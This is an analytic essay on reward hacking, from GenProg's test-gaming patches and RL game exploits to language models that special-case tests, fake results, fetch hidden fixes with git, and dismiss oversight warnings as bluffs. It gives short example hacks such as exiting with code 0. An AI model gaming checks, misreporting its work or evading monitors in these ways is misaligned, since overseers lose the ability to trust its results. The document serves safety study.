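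Of 414 GenProg patches, 304 produced wrong output on at least one test that they were supposed to have passed. The scripts that decided whether to accept a patch were often too weak. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of 78 scripts didn't check the image that the program produced. They checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally means that no error occurred.

The script that ran the tests for PHP, a programming language, was itself a PHP program. GenProg ran it using the patched version of PHP, so a patch could break the script that was grading it. If the script crashed in a certain way, GenProg counted that as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 reported PHP patches actually passed the tests. OpenAI's o3 wrote code to replace its grader, whereas GenProg's random edits could interfere with a grader even though GenProg had no representation of what a grader is.

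About 90% of the passing patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, had the same effect as a single change that removed functionality, such as deleting a block of code or making a function return early. The counts were 104 of 110 for GenProg, 37 of 44 for RSRepair and 22 of 27 for AE.

When a test exposes a fault in a feature that no other test uses, the tools can pass the whole suite by deleting the feature. For example, libtiff contained a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. The test suite included a case where the check wrongly reported an overflow, but none where it needed to report one. The tools removed the check and every test passed, but this reopened a security hole that would let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine. Another patch left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress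 non-empty files.

The libtiff patch is a small but real hazard produced by GenProg, an automated system with no model of humans. If GenProg counts as AI, the patch is a counterexample to the claim that AI hazards require such a model.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, to see how far deletion alone could go. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and it found correct patches for three bugs. GenProg's more elaborate machinery gave it no advantage over a tool that could not write new code.

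They also reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests that exposed the bad patches. It first produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added a test for each of those bugs, GenProg produced no patches. As in the worked example, better tests eliminated the hacks, but here almost no correct patches replaced them, probably partly because most correct patches were outside the space GenProg could search. A later repair project's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg's contained only three of those patches.

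Repair tools for Java produced a similar result. Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran three tools on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Two of the tools were Java versions of GenProg and Kali. The third, Nopol, used a logic solver to change or add conditions in the code. For 47 of the bugs, the tools found patches that passed all the tests, 84 patches in total. The researchers judged 11 of the patches correct and 61 incorrect, and couldn't decide on the other 12 without knowing more about the software. Even if all 12 were correct, only 27% of the passing patches would have fixed the bug.

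Those verdicts involved human judgement. One researcher analysed each patch, another reviewed the analysis, and they marked the patch as unknown if they disagreed. The researchers had built all three tools, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

When a person or a language model writes faulty code that passes the visible tests, we can ask whether they were trying to solve the problem or just made a mistake. This question has no clear meaning for GenProg, which only searches for patches that pass more tests. Its patches count as reward hacking under definitions based only on the score and the designer's intention. But GenProg can't describe that intention, while METR found it most striking that recent models can describe it and still act against it. Program repair therefore shows that optimising a weak test is enough to produce the behaviour, but not what is happening inside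 a system that understands more.

### Other cheats from evolution and reinforcement learning

Researchers who evolve programs have many stories about this. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand accounts, including several from GenProg. In one, researchers asked GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, roughly like this:

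```python
def in_order(output):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(output, output[1:]))

in_order([3, 1, 2])   # False
in_order([])          # True
```

GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order, so it passed.

In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores even though they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the target files, which caused the scoring function to give full marks to every program. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that used none because they slept forever.

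Deleting the files fits Manheim and Garrabrant's description of a cobra effect, in which the agent changes something that the designer treated as fixed. Nobody writing the scoring function had considered that the answers might disappear. Random changes to code can expose such an assumption because they aren't limited to what a reasonable programmer would try.

Evolved programs have also behaved differently during a test than outside it. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system paused after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

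Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves, so they passed the test and then went back to copying quickly. He changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the normal environment. This only partly solved the problem, because some organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks just some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors could outcompete their rivals. He finally stopped them by tracking copying speed along each family line and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

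The test removed the fast organisms it detected, and the ones it missed survived. The survivors' behaviour would look like deliberate deception in a person. Selection by the test is a form of outer-loop pressure, which Kumar and Garrabrant expected to be the weaker kind, and they may be right. Still, the case shows that a failure can become hard to detect even when the program has no model of the person looking for it, as long as the test is applied often enough and has a recognisable signature.

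RL systems have found similar shortcuts. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's score as its reward. Most people would understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing its path to reach them just as they reappeared. Although the boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players without needing to finish the race.

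Krakovna and colleagues explain this in DeepMind's *Specification gaming* post (2020). The targets were a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a value to every position and gives the agent only the change in that value. If later rewards aren't discounted, a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing overall, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. In *CoastRunners*, each lap of the lagoon earned more points, so circling was the better policy by the score the agent received.

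Dharna and colleagues describe two cases from *StarCraft II*, a war game. The researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. Instead of destroying the units, the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. In separate experiments without this damage reward, the agents learned to run out of the area where they had control. That returned their units to the game's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting, and their rewards rose. This is a little like a language model copying an existing fix, since both get credit for work that something else did.

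A physical experiment from 2002 had a similar result. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure an electronic circuit that was supposed to generate a steady, repeating signal. They deliberately left out capacitors, which such circuits usually need. The algorithm produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but the circuit was a radio receiver. It amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to be stable enough during the two milliseconds of measurement.

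Even an agent that fools people doesn't necessarily have a model of them. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object was repeating positions that had earned better ratings. Those ratings carried information about human judgement, but the agent could learn from them without understanding what a camera or a viewer is.

### How far does this evidence go?

Many of these accounts come from collections of memorable stories. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and call them "greatest hits". Such stories show that this kind of cheating is possible, but not how common it is. The program repair studies are better evidence of frequency because they examined whole sets of patches.

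The cases are also fairly old. Dharna and colleagues' paper appeared in August 2026, but its examples of systems without pretraining on human language or behaviour date from 2002 to 2024. In one of the latest, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for seeing new screens. The agent stayed in the first town, where the animated flowers and water kept producing slightly different images. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

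Most of the cheats were also shallow. Deleting code or returning nothing takes very few changes, so a random search can find these cheats by chance. Elaborate cheats and honest solutions are much harder to find this way. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) reports 1,000 attempts to evolve a solution to a simple programming exercise, starting from random programs. Each attempt used a population of 500 programs and ran for 200 generations. Three succeeded, while 529 never passed more than 75% of the test cases.

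Systems that use a language model to write the changes find more sophisticated cheats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs this way. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user reported that it had created a new kind of list and changed the meaning of "length". Its predecessor, FunSearch, found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and altered the answer to make the task easier. These cheats draw on knowledge of programming, which the models learned from text that people wrote. Knowing what a particular person wants or will notice is a different kind of knowledge, although pretraining supplies both.

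Selection still matters in these newer systems. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a language model proposed programs for graphics processors, and a simple loop kept each one that beat the current best score. Across two sets of tasks, 30% of the improvements failed to carry over to a configuration not used in the search. The paper attributes this to selection pressure alone, with no need for intent. But a language model wrote the programs, so the experiment can't rule out that knowledge from human text helped.

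Games provide some evidence that knowledge derived from humans can make hacking either more or less likely. In a 2024 experiment with the dungeon game *NetHack*, researchers trained an agent using a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent was supposed to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon, but it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, after killing it. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one looked like the Oracle, the game's reward function recorded a success. Agents trained with earlier methods hadn't found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led this one to explore more thoroughly.

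In an earlier *Minecraft* project, by contrast, more focused knowledge of what people do seems to have prevented a hack. An agent pretrained on a wide range of videos of people playing learned to exploit a glitch that made items appear in its inventory without being crafted. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human games didn't learn the exploit and went on to learn more of the game. The researchers suggested that this version had a stronger habit of crafting basic tools properly.

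People also wrote nearly all of the software involved in program repair. GenProg started with a program that mostly worked, and the Java version could insert only code that already appeared somewhere in the same program. A person had chosen the tests. Those materials carry some information about the people who made them, but GenProg could not use that information to predict what anyone wanted or would notice. It had the code, the number of tests passed, and random changes to try.

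## Does the cheating in language models come from RL or from human text?

Both RL and human text contribute. Among models with the same pretraining, those that have had more RL on automatically checked tasks usually cheat more, so human text alone can't explain the behaviour. But models learn many of their tricks from text, and a small number of examples can determine whether a model learns to cheat during RL.

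GenProg produced cheats without being trained on any text. A reasoning model is trained on a vast amount of human text before its RL begins, so its cheating could come from the RL, the text or both. Such cheating can't by itself show that AI hazards can arise without a model of humans.

The most useful evidence comes from models that share their pretraining but differ in their RL. If one of them cheats more, the text they have in common can't explain the difference. But RL might still be amplifying something the models learned from that text, so these comparisons can't show that a model would cheat without pretraining.

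### Models before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. They built eight settings that a model can game.

| Setting | What counts as gaming it |
|---|---|
| Livecode, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Livecode, hard problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
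| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Customer service | Withholding a rating link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends replacing the assistant, more often than a similar email about another product |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice, reward action | Choosing a harmful or dishonest action that earns a high reward |

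They counted data entry and the two Livecode settings as coding tasks. They then tested four pairs of models with downloadable weights. In three pairs, developers had used RL to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model: DeepSeek V3 became R1, Mistral Medium 3 became Magistral 1.2, and Qwen 2.5 32B became QwQ-32B. The fourth pair was an earlier and a later stage of OLMo-3-32B-Think. The RL for all four included mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks.

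The later model cheated more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a 10% cheating rate would become 13.2% at the low end and 27% at the high end. Averaged across the models, cheating rose in seven of the eight settings. It rose by an average of 301%, or about fourfold, in the coding settings, but by only 43% in the others.

To game the customer service setting, a model must predict which customers will leave bad ratings, which takes some knowledge of people that special-casing a faulty test doesn't require. The larger rise in cheating in the coding settings therefore suggests that RL can increase cheating without improving a model's understanding of people. But these models had practised heavily on code, so the gap may only show that habits are strongest on tasks that resemble the training.

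Some of the increase comes from greater ability, because before RL, models sometimes made so little progress on data entry that they had no chance to cheat. The OLMo pair also differs from the others because its earlier model had already learned to imitate reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both trained with RL, and its later training combined RL with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This may be why its increase was the smallest, at 32%, compared with 56% for the DeepSeek pair, the next smallest.

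After RL, the models more often mentioned facts that would help them cheat. For example, they mentioned that the data entry check would accept an answer to an unknown task. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had started thinking about these facts or had only started writing them down. They also couldn't tell whether RL had rewarded particular cheats that then spread to new settings, or had taught a general style of reasoning that makes cheats easier to find.

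If the style of reasoning were responsible, more reasoning should lead to more cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found only a weak effect. All six models cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where extra effort reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting, so some cheating doesn't depend on working out a plan.

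*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger difference between two models built on the same pretraining. The benchmark uses multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, that a model can complete honestly. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, cheated 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, cheated 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%). In one run, R1-Zero was asked to train and evaluate a machine learning model. It read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures.

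Thaman calls this comparison observational, because the two models differ in all of their training after pretraining. V3 was trained on example answers that may have taught it to work honestly, in which case some of the gap comes from R1-Zero not having that training. Thaman also reports that V3 cheated at a rate between 0.4% and 0.8% on each of four types of task. Those rates are hard to reconcile with the stated sample of ten six-step tasks per type, because a single cheat would be 1.7% of the 60 steps. The overall gap between the models is far too large for this discrepancy to change which one cheated more.

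OpenAI's models follow a similar pattern on the same benchmark. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, cheated 0.9% of the time, and o3 cheated 11.8% of the time. But RL doesn't always produce a model that cheats often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't cheat at all on the standard tasks, and Thaman describes RL as one part of their training too.

### Changing only the checker

A cleaner experiment would start with one model and change nothing except whether cheating pays. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this with logic puzzles about trains. The model sees facts about some trains, along with the direction in which each one travels, and has to write a rule that explains the directions:

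```prolog
% train1 goes east and train2 goes west
has_car(train1, car1).     has_car(train2, car2).
car_length(car1, short).   car_length(car2, long).

% an honest rule: trains with a short car go east
eastbound(Train) :- has_car(Train, Car), car_length(Car, short).

% a shortcut: just name the train
eastbound(train1).
```

A weak checker tests only whether a rule gives the right direction for each train, so it accepts both the general rule and the shortcut. A stricter checker first renames every train and car. The general rule still works, but the shortcut fails because it refers to a train by its old name. The shortcut is a form of special-casing, and the puzzle doesn't involve people.

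The researchers trained two copies of a small OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with a weak checker and one with a strict checker, and recorded the scores both checkers would have given throughout. For the copy trained on the weak checker, the two scores stayed close until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart where the maximum was 10. For the copy trained on the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. Both copies began with the same knowledge of people, so that knowledge can't explain why only one of them learned the shortcut.

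This experiment is the strongest evidence here that a flawed score causes cheating in language models. It used one small model and one type of puzzle. The model had already been through pretraining and further training on reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether a model that had never read human text would have found the shortcut.

Helff and colleagues also tested existing models on 1,000 of these puzzles. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models that they believe had no RL with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B took none either, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RL for longer, took 13. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Its honest success rate on the hardest puzzles also rose from 8% at low effort to 44% at high, so extra reasoning helped it find more honest rules as well as more shortcuts.

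Alibaba's developers saw new cheats appear during RL. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how they trained a model to fix bugs in real projects. They knew that a project's Git history could reveal the fix, so they removed the later changes and the link to the online copy. In the later stages of RL, the model began trying to restore the link with `git remote add`, or to download the project again with `git clone` or `curl`. The model needed the network to install software and read documentation, so the developers blocked only commands that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as `git` or `curl`, and told the model why the command had failed. When they inspected its work afterwards, the cheating had effectively stopped.

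The report plots the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs, over the course of RL with and without this blocker. As the model became more capable without the blocker, it learned to retrieve the fixes using Git commands. When the blocker was in place, it learned to work longer, and its average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130. The curves don't show how often the model cheated, so we can't tell from them how much of any gain was honest. The model's general ability was also improving, which could have made the new cheats possible.

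Other details of the RL matter too. *SimHack* (2026) trained the same starting model on coding tasks with different RL recipes and found very different patterns of cheating. Even repeated runs of a single recipe differed in when hacking began, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheat. Comparing two single runs can therefore mislead, although this is less of a worry for the train puzzles, because the strict checker gave the shortcut no reward.

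Like RL, training on labelled examples can produce this behaviour. Rogero describes an older case in which researchers trained image models this way to detect pneumonia. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### What models learn from text

Text could encourage cheating by teaching a model either that a particular hack exists or that AI systems tend to cheat.

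In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second possibility in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used Claude to write two large sets of fictional documents, one in which Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance and one in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. The researchers continued pretraining several models on one set or the other, a method called synthetic document finetuning, and then tested how the models behaved.

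In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In a version of Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the cheating documents and fell to 2.9% with the honest ones. The cheating documents produced no increase in one of the other models. The tasks covered much more than code. In one, the model wrote a persuasive phone review and was counted as hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults.

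The test closest to the cheating described earlier used simple Python problems in which the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. After a short round of RL that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model attempted this in 0.02% of cases without training on any documents, and in 0.09% after training on documents about Claude cheating. The behaviour was still very rare, even though the prompt showed the grading code with comments pointing out the weakness. More realistic training then reduced it to zero or nearly zero, though smaller effects on other kinds of reward hacking sometimes remained.

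The researchers described these results as preliminary, and they used an unusually large amount of text: 92 million tokens (word fragments) of honest documents and 150 million of cheating ones. They also ran a small follow-up in which RL rewarded honest and cheating answers alike. All the models came to cheat more, whichever documents they had been trained on. The documents had a clearer effect on the models' reasoning, where models trained on documents about a cheating Claude wrote about maximising reward substantially more often.

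*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining itself has a similar influence. Including discussion of misaligned AI made models less aligned, and adding more positive discussion of AI made them more aligned. The benefit of the positive text was still visible after later training. These results concern alignment in general, so they don't establish how much such text affects cheating on tests.

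However, training a model on text that describes reward hacking favourably doesn't reliably control what it learns from reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used RL on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model's cheating still led to wider misconduct.

Examples of cheating can have a much larger effect than documents about it. *Countdown-Code* first trained eight small models with RL on arithmetic puzzles where a model could edit both the puzzle and its test. Only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have cheated at any point.

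The researchers then trained the models that had stayed honest to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, and about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, turned out to be cheats. When they repeated the RL, most of the models learned to cheat, typically within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96% of attempts. When the researchers removed the cheats from the imitation data and ran the same RL on that model, its cheating stayed near zero.

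In the reweighting example, a hack can spread only after it has appeared. The o4-mini solutions probably worked by making the hack common enough to appear during RL and be rewarded. They also seem to have taught a specific method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test to report success. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through RL alone, left the test untouched and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

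The cheating may also require both text and RL. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta trained four open models on synthetic documents about how testing software works, including three ways to fool it (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, 2026). They then used RL on hard programming problems, with a prompt that didn't mention hacking. All four models learned to cheat with the methods in the documents, and the Qwen models also special-cased the tests, which wasn't one of the three methods.

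The researchers then gave code from two of these models to other AI agents as reference material, and some of the agents copied the hacks. Almost no hacks spread when the code came from models trained only on the documents or only with RL. This suggests that the combination matters, but the experiment measured how often other agents copied a hack, not how often the original models cheated. A model trained with RL alone might have cheated in ways that the other agents didn't copy or that the researchers' three detectors didn't cover.

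### Knowledge of programming and knowledge of people

None of this shows that cheating on code requires a model of humans, because much of what these models learned from text was about software. One of the hacks in the Meta documents ends the program early with exit code 0:

```python
import sys
sys.exit(0)     # stop before any test can fail
```

To use this trick, a model has to know that the testing software reads a program's exit code and treats 0 as success. People chose that convention and wrote the manuals that explain it. But once the model knows the rule, it doesn't need to predict what anyone wants, believes or will notice. It doesn't need to predict those things to use the test-file trick shown in the o4-mini examples either. An AI wrote those examples, though it had learned from human text.

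Other tasks do draw on knowledge of people. Alongside the Python problems, the Anthropic researchers measured political sycophancy, in which a model guesses a user's views from a short biography and gives the answer the user would probably like. The documents about a cheating Claude also increased sycophancy. The same text can therefore encourage both cheats that depend on understanding people and cheats that don't, and an overall rate of reward hacking may not distinguish between them.

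Copying a published fix falls somewhere in between. When the Qwen model tried to reconnect a project to GitHub, it relied on the fact that developers publish their work there. Under a broad definition, a human model includes facts like this about what people do. But this knowledge is very different from the psychological insight that Kumar and Garrabrant feared, and a list of web addresses would have worked just as well.

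Documents about a cheating Claude describe an AI's behaviour, so removing them from the training data would leave the model's knowledge of people almost untouched. But removing everything about people would probably remove most stories about AI too, since people are usually in them. An experiment that filtered out all human text at once therefore couldn't show whether the text about people or the text about AI had mattered.

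### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of human text and RL, researchers would need to vary both the text a model is trained on and whether it can cheat its tests. They could train three models of the same size from scratch. The first would train on ordinary human text. The second, a "code-only" model, would train on programs, mathematics and technical manuals, filtered to remove any account of how to cheat a test and as much information about people as possible. The third, an "exploit" model, would train on the same filtered material plus technical descriptions of known hacks. Each model would then go through RL twice from the same starting point, once with flawed tests and once with repaired ones.

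Helff's train puzzles would suit this experiment because they can be written entirely in formal notation, so a code-only model wouldn't need to understand English. Researchers would have to compare the models on puzzles that they solve honestly at similar rates. Otherwise, a weaker model might cheat more because it was stuck more often, or less because it couldn't carry out the hack.

If the code-only model learned to cheat on flawed tests about as often as the ordinary one, and neither cheated after training on repaired tests, that would suggest that optimising against a bad score is enough to produce cheating. Keeping models of humans out of AI systems would then do little about this hazard, and developers would need to fix the tests.

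If the exploit model cheated but the code-only model did not, the missing knowledge would be about software. Developers could then try to filter out descriptions of hacks without restricting what a model knows about people, although a model that programs well might rediscover the hacks.

Human-model avoidance would get the most support if only the ordinary model cheated. Even then, the cause might be stories about AI or examples of people cheating, rather than an understanding of what people think. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to train another model on text about people with those stories and examples removed. If the ordinary model cheated on a flawed test even after RL on repaired ones, it would probably have learned to cheat from its training text.

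The source of the cheating may well differ from one hack to another. GenProg's record suggests that a code-only model could find simple cheats, such as returning nothing or deleting a feature. Such a model seems much less likely to discover by trial and error that the answer to its task is on GitHub. If so, removing human text would prevent some of the more elaborate cheats, but a flawed test would still reward the simple ones.

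## When a model cheats, is it thinking about people or about the grader?

When they cheat, the OpenAI models that researchers have studied most closely seem to be thinking mainly about the grader. These models can often tell what their users want, but that doesn't reliably stop them from cheating, and RL made one of them respond more and more to what it believed an automated grader would reward. It is harder to say whether a model's idea of a grader is built from what it learned about people.

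### Knowing what the user wants

In 2025, METR tested whether o3 understood that it was cheating. After o3 produced a plan to hack one of its tasks, METR asked whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

METR then varied the instructions for a task that involved speeding up a script that finetunes a language model, while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) essentially the same. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a model can cheat by copying the reference weights instead of training. METR added four different instructions to the prompt, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response described a plan to hack.

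Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one wording worked slightly better than another. METR accepts that the scientific story was contrived and that o3 probably noticed.

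A strict prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks. But o3's results show that a model can recognise what a user wants, receive a reminder, and still cheat.

METR asked the question after o3 had written its plan, so the ten "no" answers show that o3 had the relevant knowledge, but not that it used this knowledge while planning. METR also suggests that models may treat such tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

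Unlike the boat-racing agent, o3 knew what its designers intended. It wasn't being manipulative either, since it was quite open about what it was doing in the cases METR describes. In its code for the graphics processor task, it wrote the comment "if we can see the pre-computed reference tensor we simply return it". OpenAI also ran a METR classifier over 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3, then shared the 15 chains of thought that looked most like reward hacking and 10 others chosen at random. The ones METR examined matched what o3 had described in its visible output, so there was no sign of a hidden plan to fool anyone.

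People who attempted METR's tasks understood the designers' intentions too, and had a financial incentive to score well. METR knows of only one case in which a person hacked a task the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR occasionally saw. Still, since both groups could understand the intentions, the comparison suggests that the models cheat because of how they weigh a user's intentions against a score.

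### Reasoning about what gets checked

OpenAI's work on "metagaming" gives some idea of what o3 was attending to. In a tabletop game, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A language model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task as described, such as hidden tests or a possible monitor.

The researchers followed o3 through part of its capabilities-focused RL, before any safety training. Metagaming became more common both on hard engineering tasks and on tests of the model's alignment. They also measured how often the model noted that it seemed to be in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests but stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. So on the engineering tasks, the model was thinking more about how its work would be assessed without suspecting a safety test.

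Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In one environment, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

The model's reasoning about being evaluated seems to have grown mainly when doing well on the task had an unwelcome consequence. In one question-answering test, this reasoning increased during training when the prompt warned that a high score would block the model's deployment. The researchers saw no such increase when they changed the prompt so that a low score would block deployment.

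The researchers report informally that metagaming was also common when the task was just to fix bugs in a codebase. The model considered what hidden tests would probably check and how the grader was likely to work. It did almost none of this on very simple Python exercises or single questions about AI research.

Metagaming can happen without cheating. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments during this part of the run, even as the model wrote more about reward and searched more often for a grader.

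The published excerpts contain thoughts about both software and people. In a test where honest records would reveal a breach of a required limit, the model wondered whether the scoring used a language model to judge how believable its answer was or looked for keywords. In another test, the instructions prohibited writing code to help with calculations. The model considered doing so secretly, reasoned that "they" might inspect the conversation, and decided to obey. "They" could mean OpenAI's staff, an automated monitor, or both.

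The model's vocabulary is similarly ambiguous. During training, it increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was overseeing or scoring it. In five of the alignment tests, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model seems to have used its name for almost anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

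Even a guess about hidden tests can involve some knowledge of people. A model writing the `is_leap` function might expect a hidden test for the year 2000, because programmers know that century years often cause mistakes. The model would then be predicting what a person would think to check, though this requires little psychological insight.

### A hint that contradicts the instructions

Real tasks contain many clues, which makes it hard to tell what a model is responding to. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test that researchers used on o3's training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. The model has to output a number, and a field in the prompt hints that an odd number earns the reward, contrary to the direct instruction. The "gaming rate" is how often the model follows the hint.

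Højmark and colleagues give a similar example with odd and even swapped. The user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4.

Over the course of RL, o3 increasingly favoured the hint in the toy environment. The researchers varied the prompt to find out why:

- They renamed the reward field. The model also learned to exploit fields with names like "score" and "grade", but not fields with names like "cost" or "loss". This counts against the idea that it would follow any conspicuous hint.
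- They paraphrased the instructions. The wording had a large effect, but the late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did.
- They encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. The late checkpoint decoded it in its chain of thought and still followed it.
- They stated that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it. Even with the most emphatic wording, the late checkpoint sometimes followed it.

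They also added threats of oversight to the prompt. In one version, they told the model that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The model was somewhat sensitive to this percentage, but it sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain.

Another version warned that a human would review the model's reasoning if it violated the instructions. This didn't eliminate the behaviour either, and when it persisted, the model often persuaded itself that the warning was a bluff. In one example, it reasoned that the dataset was too large for anyone to review and that "they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review".

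This reasoning is about people. The model attributes a motive to whoever wrote the warning, estimates how much work they could do, and concludes that they won't follow through. The discussion of the experiment also describes chains of thought with several layers of "they would want me to think", in which the model tries to work out what its testers expect it to believe about them.

Nobody has shown that these thoughts caused the model's choices. The hint might have already made the choice attractive, with the bluff serving as a rationalisation. The researchers describe the nested reasoning as an impression from reading many transcripts and don't report how often it occurred. Still, the transcripts show that a model focused on reward can bring in ideas about people when they seem relevant, at least in its written reasoning.

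### Are researchers reading too much into these transcripts?

Some critics object that the concept of metagaming depends on a boundary that isn't visible to the model, because a prompt doesn't specify which thoughts belong to the task. A person who sets a task often wants the model to think about what would count as a good answer, and that is hard to separate from thinking about how someone will grade it.

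In one example from OpenAI's post, the model saw a benchmark question wrapped inside another question, which asked whether the text was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. The model speculated at length about who had written the question and why. A critic could reasonably say that the outer question prompted this speculation.

The researchers agree with much of this. They describe metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that isn't harmful in itself, and they published that transcript partly because its meaning was so unclear. They write that the chain of thought doesn't directly show why the model misbehaved. But they think some cases are clearer, such as when a model obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying, even though the task never mentioned a monitor.

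A second objection is that models always trying to please a grader would constantly search users' computers for hidden tests, and most users don't see this. Critics argue that many of the bad habits users do see, such as irritating turns of phrase, look more like reflexes, because the model repeats them even when the user clearly dislikes them.

That is a good argument against the view that models always seek reward, but the researchers treat reward-seeking as something that varies with context. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal use of its coding tool, Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The figures can't be compared because they come from different models and use different units, but both suggest that explicit metagaming is rare outside training and tests.

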